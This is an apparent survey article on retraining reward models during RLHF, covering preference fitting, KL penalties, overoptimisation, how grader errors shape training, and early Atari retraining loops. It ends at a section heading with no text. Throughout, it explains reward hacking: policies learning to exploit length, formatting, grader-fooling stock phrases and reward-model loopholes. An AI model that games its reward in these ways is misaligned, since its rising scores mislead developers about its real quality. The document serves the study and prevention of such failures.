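# Retraining reward models on errors found during reinforcement learning

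## How reward models are trained, used and retrained

A reward model is a neural network that assigns a numerical score to the output of another model. Developers of language models use it in reinforcement learning, in which a model produces answers, receives a score for each, and becomes more likely to produce answers like those that scored well. Researchers call the model being trained the policy, and each answer it samples during training a rollout. A program can supply the score when it can check the answer, as with a sum or a piece of code. Nobody can write such a program for a short story or a reply to a grieving user, and human judges are too slow to score every rollout. So developers collect a limited number of human judgements, fit a reward model to them, and train the policy on the reward model's scores. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

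The fitted reward model makes mistakes, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring outputs more likely, including those scored highly by mistake. Some developers therefore retrain the reward model partway through. They collect outputs with clearly wrong scores, correct the judgements, refit the model on the enlarged data and continue reinforcement learning. Researchers have done this since 2017, but it is still unclear whether it removes the errors, delays their effects or replaces them with new ones.

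### From preference pairs to a score

Annotators usually compare answers instead of scoring them. A preference pair consists of two responses to one prompt, with a mark on the better one. To turn comparisons into scores, developers borrow a model that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, an online textbook, starts from the assumption that every item has a hidden positive strength, and that a judge picks A over B with a probability equal to A's share of their combined strength. Writing each strength as e raised to a score r gives

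P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

The right-hand side is the logistic function of the score difference. It equals one half when the scores are equal and approaches one as A's score rises further above the other score. Training reduces the loss, which for each pair is the negative logarithm of the probability that the reward model assigned to the annotator's choice.

Suppose the reward model gives response A a score of 2 and response B a score of 1. From the difference of 1, it predicts that a person prefers A with probability 0.73. If the annotator did prefer A, the loss is 0.31. If the annotator preferred B, which the model gave a probability of only 0.27, the loss is 1.31. The size of the loss gradient with respect to the score difference is one minus the probability of the actual choice, so it is 2.7 times as large for the wrongly ordered pair as for the correctly ordered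 one. For a pair that the model already orders correctly by five points, it is less than 0.01. A good part of the reason to retrain on errors is that a thousand more of these easy pairs would barely change the model.

Only differences count. Adding ten to every score changes none of the probabilities, so a score of 12 means nothing on its own.

A reward model is usually a language model with a small extra layer that outputs one number instead of the next word. Lambert notes that developers usually make only one pass over the preference data, because more passes make the model more likely to memorise it.

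### Training the policy on the score

In a common form of policy training, the policy samples several responses to a prompt, the reward model scores each one, and the algorithm subtracts the group's mean score from each score to get that response's advantage. Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and responses with a negative advantage less likely.

Left alone, this process can carry the policy a long way from sensible text. The traditional restraint is a penalty based on the KL divergence, a measure of how far the policy's output distribution has moved from that of its starting model:

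training reward = r(x, y) − β · log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) )

Here x is the prompt, y the response, π the policy's probability for that response and π_ref the starting model's probability for it. Averaged over the policy's own rollouts, the logarithm is the KL divergence. The coefficient β sets the size of the penalty for moving away from the starting model. For a response that has become a hundred times as likely as it was at the start, the penalty is 4.6β. That is 0.23 points when β is 0.05, a noticeable fraction of the one-point gap in the example above, but only about 0.0005 points when β is 0.0001.

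The penalty also determines the policy that training would reach if it ran to completion. Lambert's *Lecture 10* shows that this policy multiplies the starting model's probability for each response by exp(r/β), where r is the response's score and β is the strength of the penalty, then rescales the results to sum to one. One extra point of score, deserved or not, multiplies a response's relative probability by about 7 when β is 0.5 and by nearly 500 million when β is 0.05. Real runs stop well short of that limit, but a weak penalty cannot keep the policy from exploiting a large scoring error if training continues long enough.

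Ziegler and colleagues, who brought RLHF to language models in 2019, varied β during training. They set a target divergence and used a controller that raised β when the policy's divergence was above the target and lowered β when it was below. Later developers mostly went back to a small fixed value, and by 2026 many had dropped the penalty altogether for tasks with checkable answers. Lambert lists the recipes for the open models GLM-5 and Kimi K3 among those without a penalty. Learned reward models are much more prone to exploitation than programmatic checks, and the penalty has remained the main way to limit exploitation when training with them.

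### Why the score stops tracking quality

Developers usually sample the responses in the first preference pairs from the starting model, so the reward model is most accurate on that model's responses. Every successful update makes the policy's responses less like them.

Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) show in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that more data of the original kind does not fix this. The reward-model parameters that best fit unlimited pairs from the starting model can never do better on a later policy's responses than the parameters that best fit pairs from that policy. The two typically tie only at the first update, when the policy is still the starting model. This result assumes, realistically, that no setting of the parameters reproduces human judgement exactly. Every fit is then a compromise that favours whatever was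 common in the data. A finite set of pairs makes the problem worse, because responses that the starting model almost never produced are absent from it.

The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes what happens in those thinly covered regions. Early in training, high scores go with real quality. Later, the score depends mainly on superficial traits that used to accompany good answers, such as length, tidy formatting or an authoritative tone. Reward hacking means raising the reward in a way that does not improve what the reward was meant to measure.

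The learned score is a proxy reward, a stand-in for the judgement that developers care about. Measuring the gap between the two during training would take a constant supply of human judges, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton replaced the humans with a second model. As Lambert summarises the set-up in *Lecture 9*, a reward model with 6 billion parameters supplies the gold reward, which is treated as the truth. Smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, learn from preference pairs that the gold model labels. The policy trains only on a proxy's reward, and both models score its outputs. The proxy reward keeps climbing while the gold reward rises, peaks and falls. Training past that peak is overoptimisation. With larger proxies, the gold reward peaks later and declines more gently. The simulation is limited because the gold model is itself learned and may be easier to imitate than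 people are.

The over-optimisation chapter of *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* distinguishes overoptimisation from overfitting, which is easy to confuse with it. A reward model overfits when it memorises its training pairs, so that its accuracy rises on those pairs and falls on held-out pairs. Both figures measure the same task, and a developer can spot the problem before any policy training begins. Overoptimisation happens to the policy, which gets better at earning the score on new and old prompts alike, while the score no longer matches the goal. A reward model that hasn't overfitted can still lead to overoptimisation, because the held-out pairs usually come from the same source as the training pairs and don't include the later policy's responses. Overfitting does add errors that a policy can exploit, as does a reward model's inability to represent human preferences, which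 held-out testing can't repair.

### The retraining loop

The obvious response is to retrain the reward model on the policy's current outputs. The retraining loop has five steps, and at each one the developer makes a choice that can change the result.

The first step is to detect errors, and the most common sign is an external benchmark score that falls while the reward-model score rises. This shows that something has gone wrong but not which outputs are responsible. Finding those requires reading rollouts. Human spot checks can catch faults that no benchmark covers, but they reach only a small share of the output, and a language model can read more. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues, 2026), a large language model read 32 rollouts after every fifth training step, together with their scores and the sign of each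 advantage. It was asked to name undesirable habits among the rollouts that training was reinforcing, and a habit counted only if it appeared under at least two different prompts. At that sampling rate, a habit present in a fifth of all rollouts will almost certainly appear at least twice in a single check, while one present in one rollout in a hundred has about a 4% chance of doing so.

Developers can also look for errors without having anyone read the outputs, by using an ensemble. This is a set of reward models, for instance several copies that start from different random values and learn from the same pairs. The copies agree where the data settle the matter, and where they disagree the score is a guess. A developer can send the disputed outputs to annotators or lower the reward for them during training. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) lists penalties for uncertain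 rewards and retraining as separate families of remedy, though one ensemble could serve both. An ensemble misses errors that all its members share. If every annotator was a little too fond of long answers, every copy will overrate length and the copies will not disagree about it. Bai and colleagues at Anthropic made a related check in 2022. They split their preference data in half, fitted a reward model to each half, trained a policy on one model and scored it with both. After roughly 150,000 training samples, gains on the first model stopped carrying over to the second. This comparison exposes the quirks of one model, but it also misses biases that run through the whole data set. Neither method settles what standard counts as correct or how rare an error is worth looking for.

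The second step is labelling, in which a person or an automated method supplies the corrected judgement. Human annotators are closest to the target but cost the most. In simulations, the gold reward model supplies the labels. Baldo and colleagues built pairs automatically. The rejected response showed at least one of the habits on their list, while the preferred response to the same prompt showed none and also had a high score from the old reward model. Requiring a high score is a simple quality check, but any error of the old model that is not yet on the list can pass into the new data. If the two responses in a pair differ in length, tone and accuracy all at once, the reward model can fit the label using any of the three.

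Ackermann and colleagues reuse the old pairs, weighting each one by how much more likely its two responses have become under the current policy. A pair whose responses are each three times as likely gets nine times the weight. This avoids the cost of new labels but can do little about an exploit that doesn't appear in the old pairs.

The third step combines the new pairs with the old ones. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, distinguish three ways to do this: train on only the newest pairs, pool all pairs so far, or sample from each round so that the total stays constant. Pooling makes each round of reward-model training take more compute than the last. Using only the newest pairs takes little compute, but it may leave the reward model inaccurate on ordinary responses that earlier data covered well. The proportion of new pairs to old is a separate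 choice. Baldo and colleagues added about 15,000 pairs to about 30,000, so that a third of the mixture dealt with known exploits.

A developer can retrain the reward model from the same base language model each round, as Wolf and colleagues do, or continue from the previous reward model with small updates while the policy is still training. The newest reward model can replace the earlier ones, or the developer can combine them all by training the policy on their average score, their lowest score, or the score from a single model whose parameters are the average of theirs. Taking the lowest score means that an exploit earns a high reward only if every model in the set scores it highly, but it requires running all of them on every rollout.

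The last step is to train the policy again. Restarting from the original model discards the exploits, but also the useful progress and the computing time behind it. Resuming from the latest policy keeps the progress along with any exploits, which training with the new reward model then has to remove. Wolf and colleagues also test a compromise that starts from a point between the previous round's first and last parameters. The starting point can also affect the KL penalty. If each round measures divergence from its own first policy, the total distance from the original model can keep growing, because the penalty doesn't count the divergence from earlier rounds.

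### Three possible outcomes

Wolf and colleagues describe three possible outcomes of the loop. It might resolve overoptimisation by making the reward model accurate enough that further training of the policy keeps improving true quality. It might only postpone the problem, so that true quality still peaks, but after more training. Or it might repeat the problem in new forms, with the policy switching to a new exploit in each round. Their experiments measure how the gap between proxy and gold reward changes over four rounds.

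There is a mathematical case for taking the third possibility seriously. The policy produces the reward model's next training data, so changing the policy changes both the score it earns now and the reward model that comes out of the next fit. Standard algorithms compute only the first effect. Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, derive the missing term and argue that a policy trained with it would steer away from outputs that the reward model currently overrates. Without the term, they argue, the policy can settle on poor outputs with high scores, and refitting on those outputs can strengthen the errors that gave them high scores. In their small-scale experiments, this was most likely when the reward model was too limited to represent the true judgement. The derivation assumes that the reward model's loss has a single best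 solution, which is not true of large neural networks in general, so it establishes a mechanism but gives little indication of how often it occurs in real training runs.

The first two outcomes are hard to tell apart from a single run. If the score and the benchmark diverged at step 100 in the first round but have not diverged by step 200 in the second, the errors may be gone, or the run may have been too short to reach them.

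## How a scoring error changes the policy

The damage a scoring error does depends on how the error varies from one response to the next and how often the policy produces the responses it affects. The size of the error is a poor guide. A ten-point error can leave the policy unchanged if it is the same for every response, while a one-point error in favor of a response that the policy almost never produces can make that response appear in nearly every rollout.

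### The extra term in the gradient

Take a single prompt and let y be a possible response to it. Let r(y) now stand for the true reward, the value that the response deserves by the developer's own standard, and let e(y) be the reward model's error. The score is their sum:

s(y) = r(y) + e(y)

Training adjusts the policy's parameters in the direction that raises the average score fastest. That direction is the gradient, and for a policy π it equals

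∇E[s] = E[ s(y) ∇log π(y) ]

Here E is an average over the policy's own rollouts, and ∇log π(y) is the direction that makes y more likely. Substituting the sum for the score splits the gradient in two:

∇E[s] = E[ r(y) ∇log π(y) ] + E[ e(y) ∇log π(y) ]

The left-hand term is the update that the developer wants. The other is everything that the reward model's mistakes add to it.

An error in the reward model affects the policy only if it is larger for some responses than for others. An error of the same size on every response adds nothing to the average policy gradient, because probabilities sum to one and the average of ∇log π(y) is therefore zero. A reward model that overrates every response by ten points trains the same policy as a perfect one.

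Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training*, use a version of this result for features of a response, such as its length or its number of headers. If f(y) measures a feature, a small update changes its average by roughly

η Cov(f, s) = η Cov(f, r) + η Cov(f, e)

where η is the step size and Cov is the covariance across responses to the same prompt. Suppose a reward model adds an undeserved half point to any response that closes with a summary, and one response in five does so. The covariance between feature and error is 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.8, or 0.08. If only one response in a hundred has a summary, it is about 0.005. The error on each affected response is the same, but the push towards summaries is 16 times weaker. The push grows as the habit spreads, peaks when half of all responses have it, and fades when few responses without it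 remain. By the end of Baldo and colleagues' creative-writing run, almost every story contained the word "galactic".

Wang and colleagues tested the formula by deliberately introducing errors, retraining copies of a reward model to give more or less credit for headers, list markers and two other features. Before any reinforcement learning, they sampled responses from the current policy and computed how each feature covaried with the change in score. They then did 54 training runs, starting from six partly trained policies. They excluded two of the eight altered reward models because responses under them reached the length limit. For the other six, the covariance correctly predicted the direction of all 20 changes for which the forecast had a consistent sign, and it explained 82% of the change in headers, list markers and length after 200 steps. A more obvious predictor, based on how much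 the score falls when the feature is deleted from a response, explained 50%.

Almost all of that gap came from length. One reward model had learned to favour headers, and responses with headers tended to be longer, so longer responses scored higher and the policy's responses grew longer too. The deletion method explained 7% of the change in length, and the covariance explained 84%. Both an error about one feature and its correction therefore also affect other features that tend to accompany it in the policy's own responses.

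The formula describes a small step, and the covariances change as the policy moves. Wang and colleagues also forecast how each altered reward model would change the gap between proxy and gold reward. Over steps 20 to 30, the forecast ranking almost perfectly matched the actual one, with a rank correlation of 0.94. By step 200 the correlation had fallen to −0.77. The order held up when they replaced the reward model with one trained on more data, which is closer to what developers do. These results all come from one small policy with 1.7 billion parameters.

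### Errors that average out and errors that do not

If the error were a fresh random draw each time, unrelated to the response, the extra term would be the average error times the average of ∇log π(y). The average of ∇log π(y) is zero, so the expected gradient would stay the same. Each update would be noisier, because it uses a limited number of rollouts, and training would take longer. Using four times as many rollouts would halve that noise.

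A frozen reward model does not make errors of this kind, because its parameters stay fixed while the policy trains. It gives the same response the same score every time, so a mistake in that score recurs whenever the policy samples the response. This is true even if the mistake came from an annotator who clicked the wrong button, because fitting the reward model has turned it into a fixed function of the text.

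Some of the error does average out across responses. A policy rarely writes the same long response twice, and if the errors on different responses were unrelated, a habit that appears in thousands of them would be underrated about as much as overrated. The part of the error that the responses share does not average out. A neural network tends to give similar texts similar scores, so that part can be large, and it is the part that a policy can learn to produce.

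### One mistake in a group of four

The same thing happens on a small scale in the advantages within a single group. Suppose the policy samples four answers to one question, and a grader, which is a program or model, gives 1 to each answer it marks right and 0 to each answer it marks wrong. A false positive is a wrong answer that the grader accepts, and a false negative is a right answer that it rejects.

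| Answers | Scores | Mean | Advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two right, two wrong, no error | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0.5 | +0.5, +0.5, −0.5, −0.5 |
| The same, but the grader accepts the third | 1, 1, 1, 0 | 0.75 | +0.25, +0.25, +0.25, −0.75 |
| All wrong, no error | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| All wrong, but the grader accepts the first | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.25 | +0.75, −0.25, −0.25, −0.25 |
| Only the first right, but the grader rejects it | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |

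With two right answers in the group, the false positive moves the third answer's advantage from −0.5 to +0.25. Training now reinforces this wrong answer as strongly as the two right ones, whose advantages have halved. The fourth answer is no worse than the third, but training discourages it more strongly than before.

A false positive does more damage when every answer in the group is wrong. Without the error, the group would not change the policy. With it, the wrongly rewarded answer gets an advantage of +0.75, more than a right answer gets in the error-free group, and is the only answer reinforced. Baldo and colleagues compute advantages as in the table. The original form of the algorithm, GRPO, also divides them by the standard deviation of the group's scores. This raises the false positive's advantage to +1.73, while each right answer in the error-free group gets +1.

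Hard questions are therefore the most exposed to false positives. If the grader accepts 5% of wrong answers at random, a group of four wrong answers has a 19% chance of containing at least one false positive, and a group of 16 has a 56% chance. False negatives do less harm on these questions. If the grader rejects the only right answer in a group, the group doesn't change the policy, and an opportunity to learn is lost.

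### Random and exploitable errors in a grader

How much error can training tolerate? If the mistakes are random, a great deal. Let a be the probability that the grader accepts a wrong answer and b the probability that it rejects a right one, and suppose for now that neither depends on what the answer contains. A right answer then has an expected score of 1 − b, and a wrong one has an expected score of a. One formula covers both cases, with r equal to 1 for right and 0 for wrong:

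E[score] = a + (1 − a − b) r

The leading a is a constant, so it does not affect the gradient. The factor 1 − a − b shrinks the gradient without changing its direction. With a = 0.1 and b = 0.2, the expected update is 70% of its error-free size.

Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, prove this relation and use it to undo the error. Subtracting a from the score and dividing by 1 − a − b gives a corrected reward whose expected value is the true reward. They also point out that GRPO cancels any such rescaling when it subtracts the group mean and divides by the standard deviation, so the correction makes no difference unless the developer applies it after that stage.

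According to *Rate or Fate?* (2026), the sign of the factor determines how the policy changes over a whole run. When the factor is positive, the share of wrong answers shrinks towards zero. When it is zero, the policy drifts at random, and when it is negative, wrong answers come to dominate. On this account, a grader that accepts 40% of wrong answers and rejects 40% of right ones would still train the policy correctly, but slowly.

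This all assumes that a and b do not depend on the content of the answer. Suppose instead that the grader accepts 90% of wrong answers that open with a certain stock phrase, but only 1% of other wrong answers. It accepts 85% of right answers, with or without the phrase. If 5% of wrong answers open with the phrase at the start of training, the average false-positive rate is 5.5% and the factor is about 0.80. But a wrong answer with the phrase has a higher expected score than a right answer, so the policy can raise its score by using the phrase. As it does, the average false-positive rate climbs towards 90% and the factor falls towards −0.05, so the developer's forecast is wrong even though the initial measurements behind it were correct.

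The stock phrase is a realistic example, since Cai and colleagues cite measurements in which language-model graders accepted between 35% and 67% of wrong answers that opened with a line about solving the problem step by step. They acknowledge that errors that depend on content break their assumptions, and treat the rates a and b as averages that remove only part of the bias. *Rate or Fate?* also notes that the two rates may drift as the policy changes.

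In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) define random errors as those whose rates stay constant throughout training, and systematic errors as a function of the question and the answer. The rates of systematic errors therefore change when the policy learns to trigger or avoid them. In their arithmetic experiments, systematic false positives could stall training or destroy the policy's accuracy even when very rare at the start. Less contrived errors can do less damage. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) finds that naturally occurring false positives from weak graders did not grow on average, although the rewards for real bugs clustered on predictable tasks.

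### What the KL penalty allows

The KL penalty ought to limit how far an error can carry the policy, and one can calculate the limit. Training with the penalty maximises

Σ π(y) s(y) − β Σ π(y) log( π(y) / π_ref(y) )

over all sets of probabilities that sum to one. At the maximum, moving a little probability from one response to another cannot improve the total. The derivative with respect to π(y) must therefore be the same for every response:

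s(y) − β log( π(y) / π_ref(y) ) − β = constant

Solving for π(y) gives the optimum that Lambert describes,

π(y) = π_ref(y) exp( s(y)/β ) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities sum to one. For two responses A and B, Z cancels out of the ratio, and writing each score as true reward plus error gives

π(A)/π(B) = π_ref(A)/π_ref(B) × exp( (r_A − r_B)/β ) × exp( (e_A − e_B)/β )

An error of size e on A alone multiplies its odds against B by exp(e/β).

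Suppose a response has a starting probability of 1 in 1,000 and is exactly as good as the alternatives, but the reward model overrates it by one point. If β is 0.1, the error multiplies the response's odds by exp(10), about 22,000, which raises them from 1:999 to about 22:1. The policy now produces this response about 96% of the time. The average score has risen by 0.96, the penalty offsets 0.64 of that gain, and true quality has not changed.

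At this optimum, even a rare response can become likely through a small scoring error, because the error needed grows only with the logarithm of the response's rarity. An error of 0.69 would raise the response's probability to one half. If the response had started at one in a million, an error of 1.38 would be enough.

Rarity matters much more during training than at its endpoint. The policy has to sample a response before the reward model can overrate it, and even with exact gradients, a less probable response contributes less to the update. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) analyse this for simplified policies in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*. The simplest case has two equally good responses, each with its own parameter, and no KL penalty. If the reward model overrates one response by one point, the paper's equations imply that its probability p grows at a rate proportional to p²(1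 − p)². The probability takes about 54 units of training time to reach one half if it starts at 1 in 100, and about 506 if it starts at 1 in 1,000.

Shang and colleagues also prove that an error on a sufficiently improbable set of responses has a negligible effect over a limited period of training. The maximum probability that their theorem allows for this set shrinks exponentially with training time. For a one-point error, response features of length one and one unit of time, the theorem guarantees that the policy stays within 1% of its error-free course only if that probability is below about one in a million. The response in the example is a thousand times too common for that guarantee, though the two-response calculation suggests that the bound is very cautious. However, a language model has no separate parameter for each response. If a rare response shares the overrated feature with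 common ones, reinforcing the common ones also makes the rare one more probable, and it can become common much sooner.

Wang and colleagues measured how close real runs come to the optimum. With β at 0.005, the optimum implies that a feature moves by 200 times its covariance with the change in reward. After 200 steps, the features had moved by 41 to 49 times the covariance. In runs of 400 steps at three values of β, the policy's response to added credit for formatting levelled off, but its final size depended on β only about half as strongly as the formula implies. Training behaved as if β were about 0.0065 larger than its nominal value, although in a later test the addition was smaller for increases in credit and absent for cuts. An addition of 0.0065 would barely affect the 96% at a β of 0.1, but would more than halve the exponent at 0.005. A stronger penalty limited how far the policy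 moved towards the favoured feature, but had no visible effect on how fast it moved at first.

### When a few errors are enormous

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) ask in *Catastrophic Goodhart* whether the penalty can limit the effect of errors at all if a few are extremely large. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. Their answer depends on the tail of the score distribution, which describes how quickly very high scores become rare. A tail is heavy if it falls more slowly than any exponential.

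Suppose the chance of a score above t falls as 1/t³, which is a heavy tail. The starting model then scores above 100 once in a million responses. A policy that does so once in a hundred responses gains at least one point of average score, with a KL divergence of about 0.08 from the starting model. The same gain requires less divergence at higher scores. The starting model scores above 10,000 once in a trillion responses, and a policy that does so once in ten thousand also gains at least a point, with a divergence of less than 0.002. With a light tail, where the chance of exceeding t falls as exp(−t), producing scores above 100 and 10,000 at those same increased rates requires divergences of about 0.94 and 1.0.

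If scores have a heavy tail, a policy can achieve an arbitrarily high average score while staying arbitrarily close to the starting model. If errors produce the extreme scores, the policy is no better than the starting model, because it still behaves like that model almost all the time. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart. They also prove that weakening the penalty raises true quality without bound if error and true quality are independent, both have light tails, and quality has no upper limit.

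To see which case applies, they examined two open reward models. One of them, Starling 7B-alpha, scored 16,000 responses from a chat model, and the scores were close to a normal distribution, which has a light tail. It was less clear whether the scores for random strings of tokens had a light tail. They also searched for token sequences with very high scores. The best one they found was so improbable that producing it 1% of the time would add more than 13 units of divergence for a gain of under 0.03 points. The search covered a tiny part of the possible sequences, so it cannot rule out heavy tails.

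The proof shows that such a policy exists, but not that training would find it. Baldo and colleagues' runs sampled about 100,000 responses, with 512 rollouts in each of 200 steps. A response that the starting model produces once in a trillion would almost certainly not be among them.

If ordinary reward models have light-tailed errors, the theorem for such errors seems to imply that overoptimisation should not happen, yet the gold reward in Gao, Schulman and Hilton's simulations rises and then falls. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the theorem does not apply because it assumes that error is independent of quality. In a counterexample they give, errors average zero at every level of quality, but responses of middling quality have large errors and all others have none. Selecting ever higher scores then yields almost only middling responses, because only their errors are large enough to produce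 the highest scores.

Errors that depend on content look like the more serious problem in practice. A developer can remove heavy tails by capping the scores, and a grader that outputs only 0 or 1 has none. The one-point error in the earlier example fits within these limits and still produces the 96% result.

### Why test accuracy predicts so little

Developers usually judge a reward model by its accuracy, the share of held-out preference pairs it orders correctly. Suppose the reward model in the example is right about every response except the one it overrates. A pair drawn from the starting model includes that response about 0.2% of the time, so the accuracy is at least 99.8%, and the average error on the starting model's responses is 0.001 points. At the optimum, the same reward model has an average error of 0.96 points, only because the responses it scores have changed.

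That error was harmless because the response was as good as any other. If the response is instead 0.3 points worse than the alternatives and still overrated by one point, the optimal policy produces it 52% of the time, and true reward falls by about 0.16. Regret is the shortfall in true reward from the best available policy. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang and colleagues, 2024) proves that a sufficiently small test error guarantees low regret. But it also proves that for any fixed test error, there are data distributions on which a reward model can achieve that error and still lead to a policy with high regret, and that penalties like the KL term do not remove the problem. This is a worst-case result and does not indicate how often real preference data have such distributions. The guarantee is hard to use for language models because excluding a large error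 on a rare response requires an average error that is small compared with that response's probability, and nearly every possible text is very improbable.

Training also selects for overrated responses. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, trained models to answer questions about images and used a much larger model to judge which outputs were hacking the reward. In several settings, hacking was more common among outputs that scored higher than the starting model's answer than among all outputs. They conclude that reinforcement learning creates new failures. The comparison does not fully support that conclusion, because selecting high-scoring outputs would yield more overrated ones even without training. It does show that a developer who checks only the outputs whose scores rose will see an unrepresentative proportion of errors.

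A natural remedy is to measure accuracy on the policy's own responses. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) used a strong reward model as the true reward and trained five others on different mixtures of the policy's own pairs and outside pairs. The model trained only on outside pairs ordered 76% of outside pairs correctly, but only 59% of pairs from the policy it was about to train. The model trained only on the policy's own pairs ordered 63% of outside pairs and 66% of the policy's pairs correctly. Reward models that did well on outside pairs and badly on the policy's own tended to cause reward hacking. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) reports the same mismatch in practice, where higher scores on RewardBench, a standard accuracy test, did not necessarily lead to better policies. With a 7-billion-parameter reward model, the policy tended to gain reward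 by writing longer answers, while response length was much more stable with a 72-billion-parameter model.

A perfectly accurate reward model can still train a policy slowly, because accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, while the gradient depends on the distances between them. If the model gives nearly equal scores to all the responses that a policy is likely to produce, the gradient almost vanishes. Razin and colleagues measure this spread as reward variance and prove that the time needed for a given improvement is at least proportional to the variance raised to the power −1/3. Dividing the variance by 1,000 therefore makes that minimum time ten times as long.

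Razin and colleagues built a reward model that ordered every pair correctly but kept the scores close together, and put all the models on a common scale. The policy trained on it improved more slowly than policies trained on much less accurate models. After one pass over the prompts, the rise in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.51 with accuracy on outside pairs. The negative correlation is partly due to including that artificial model, and they note that the relationship depends on which models are compared. The average of variance and accuracy was the best predictor, with a correlation of 0.94. The runs lasted only six passes, and accuracy matters more in longer runs because of the risk of overoptimisation.

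Retraining the reward model to penalize an exploit can correct the policy only where some rollouts in a group lack the exploit or show less of it. Suppose that every rollout shows the exploit, and the retrained model takes two points off any response that shows it. Every score in the group falls by two points, and so does the mean, so no advantage changes. If a developer resumes training from a policy that has thoroughly learned the exploit, the reward model may penalize the exploit correctly without changing the policy.

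Shang and colleagues, from the same group as Razin, argue that accuracy also penalizes reward models for errors that are harmless or even helpful. A wrong score usually does no harm if it is still below the policy's current average, because training pushes that response down anyway. In one of their simulations, the best response had a true reward of 1, a mediocre one that the policy was more likely to produce had 0.8, and all others had −1. Trained on the true reward, the policy first settled on the mediocre response and stayed there for a long time. When they wrongly scored the mediocre response at −1, the policy went straight to the best one.

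One revised accuracy measure does not count a misordered pair as an error if the worse response scores below the policy's average. In tests on four language models, each trained with 13 different reward models, the measure usually predicted the gain in true reward better than ordinary accuracy did, but its correlation with that gain stayed below 0.4 and was negative in some settings.

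## The first retraining loops, from Atari games to chat assistants

Researchers proposed a reward that adapts to the policy before anyone trained a language model on human preferences. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) described reinforcement learning as a contest in which the agent tries anything that might raise its reward while the reward function stays fixed. Their running example was a cleaning robot that earns reward for seeing no mess and so closes its eyes. They suggested turning the reward function into a second agent that would look for situations the first agent rates highly but a person would rate poorly. The second agent would have to be more powerful than the first.

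Amodei and colleagues also list nearly the opposite remedy, which is to fit the reward function in advance and freeze it. This would stop the agent from influencing the reward function but would also rule out later corrections. Amodei and colleagues tested neither remedy. The loops that followed were a modest version of the adaptive remedy, with no second agent. They relied on the policy's own search for reward to turn up overrated behaviour that people could then label.

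### Atari games

A year later, in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained policies to control simulated robots and to play seven Atari games without seeing the score. Three processes ran in parallel, without waiting for one another. One trained the policy on the reward model's current scores. Another showed a person pairs of one- to two-second clips of the policy's behavior and asked which was better. The third fitted the reward model to the answers. In the Atari runs, the first 500 pairs came from an untrained policy and the rest from the policy as it learned. The reward model trained only on the latest 3,000 labels, so that old labels would not outweigh new ones.

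The researchers used an ensemble of three reward models to choose which pairs of clips to show annotators. They drew ten times as many pairs as they needed and kept those on which the models disagreed most. This was an early attempt to send annotators the pairs the reward model was likely to get wrong, and it didn't clearly work. In some tasks the policy did better when the researchers picked pairs at random. Researchers on a follow-up Atari project also found no improvement over random choice and dropped the method.

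Collecting labels throughout training mattered much more. Christiano and colleagues compared the full loop with a version that collected every label at the start of training. In both versions, a simulated annotator supplied about 5,000 labels, always preferring the clip with the higher game score. The policies with only early labels did poorly. In Pong, some learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, and repeated the same volley endlessly. Christiano and colleagues explain that a policy meets different situations as it learns, so the early clips had taught the reward model only part of the true reward. Early Pong clips presumably showed the player losing many points and winning few, which would fit the result.

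Retraining produced this gain, since the two versions had almost the same number of labels from the same faultless annotator and differed in when the clips were collected. The gain would probably be smaller for a language model, which already writes fluent text before reinforcement learning begins, whereas the early Atari clips came from a policy that had learned nothing.

The follow-up, *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018), covered nine games and first trained each policy on recordings of an expert player. Ibarz and colleagues also took the final reward model from the best run of each game, froze it and trained a new policy on it from scratch. In no game was the new policy significantly better than policies trained alongside their reward models, even though a finished reward model should make learning easier. In Hero, Montezuma's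 Revenge and Private Eye it was much worse, and its game score collapsed while the predicted reward rose.

Each frozen model had gone through a full retraining loop with 6,800 labels, yet some still had loopholes large enough to ruin a policy. The original policies had presumably never exploited these loopholes often enough for the annotator to see them. Even during the loop, the game score sometimes fell for a while as the predicted reward rose, especially when the labels were noisy, but the hacking persisted only when the labels stopped. Ibarz and colleagues conclude that continuing feedback effectively prevents reward hacking in Atari games. That is enough if a developer stops training the policy when the labelling stops, but not if they want to reuse the reward model on the next policy.

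In most of these runs, the annotator was again a program that read the game score. With human annotators, results were clearly worse in Breakout, Montezuma's Revenge and Pong. The annotators tended to favour clips where the player seemed to be exploring in a promising direction, so the reward model learned to give high reward to the appearance of exploring. Policies then got stuck repeating fruitless movements. More labels from the same annotators would not have corrected this, because the error was in the labels.

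*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, a research agenda also published in 2018, expressed less confidence than Ibarz and colleagues. It said that improving the reward model could in principle solve this kind of reward hacking, but that whether this works in practice was one of the biggest open questions about the approach.

### Summaries and the cost of continuous labelling

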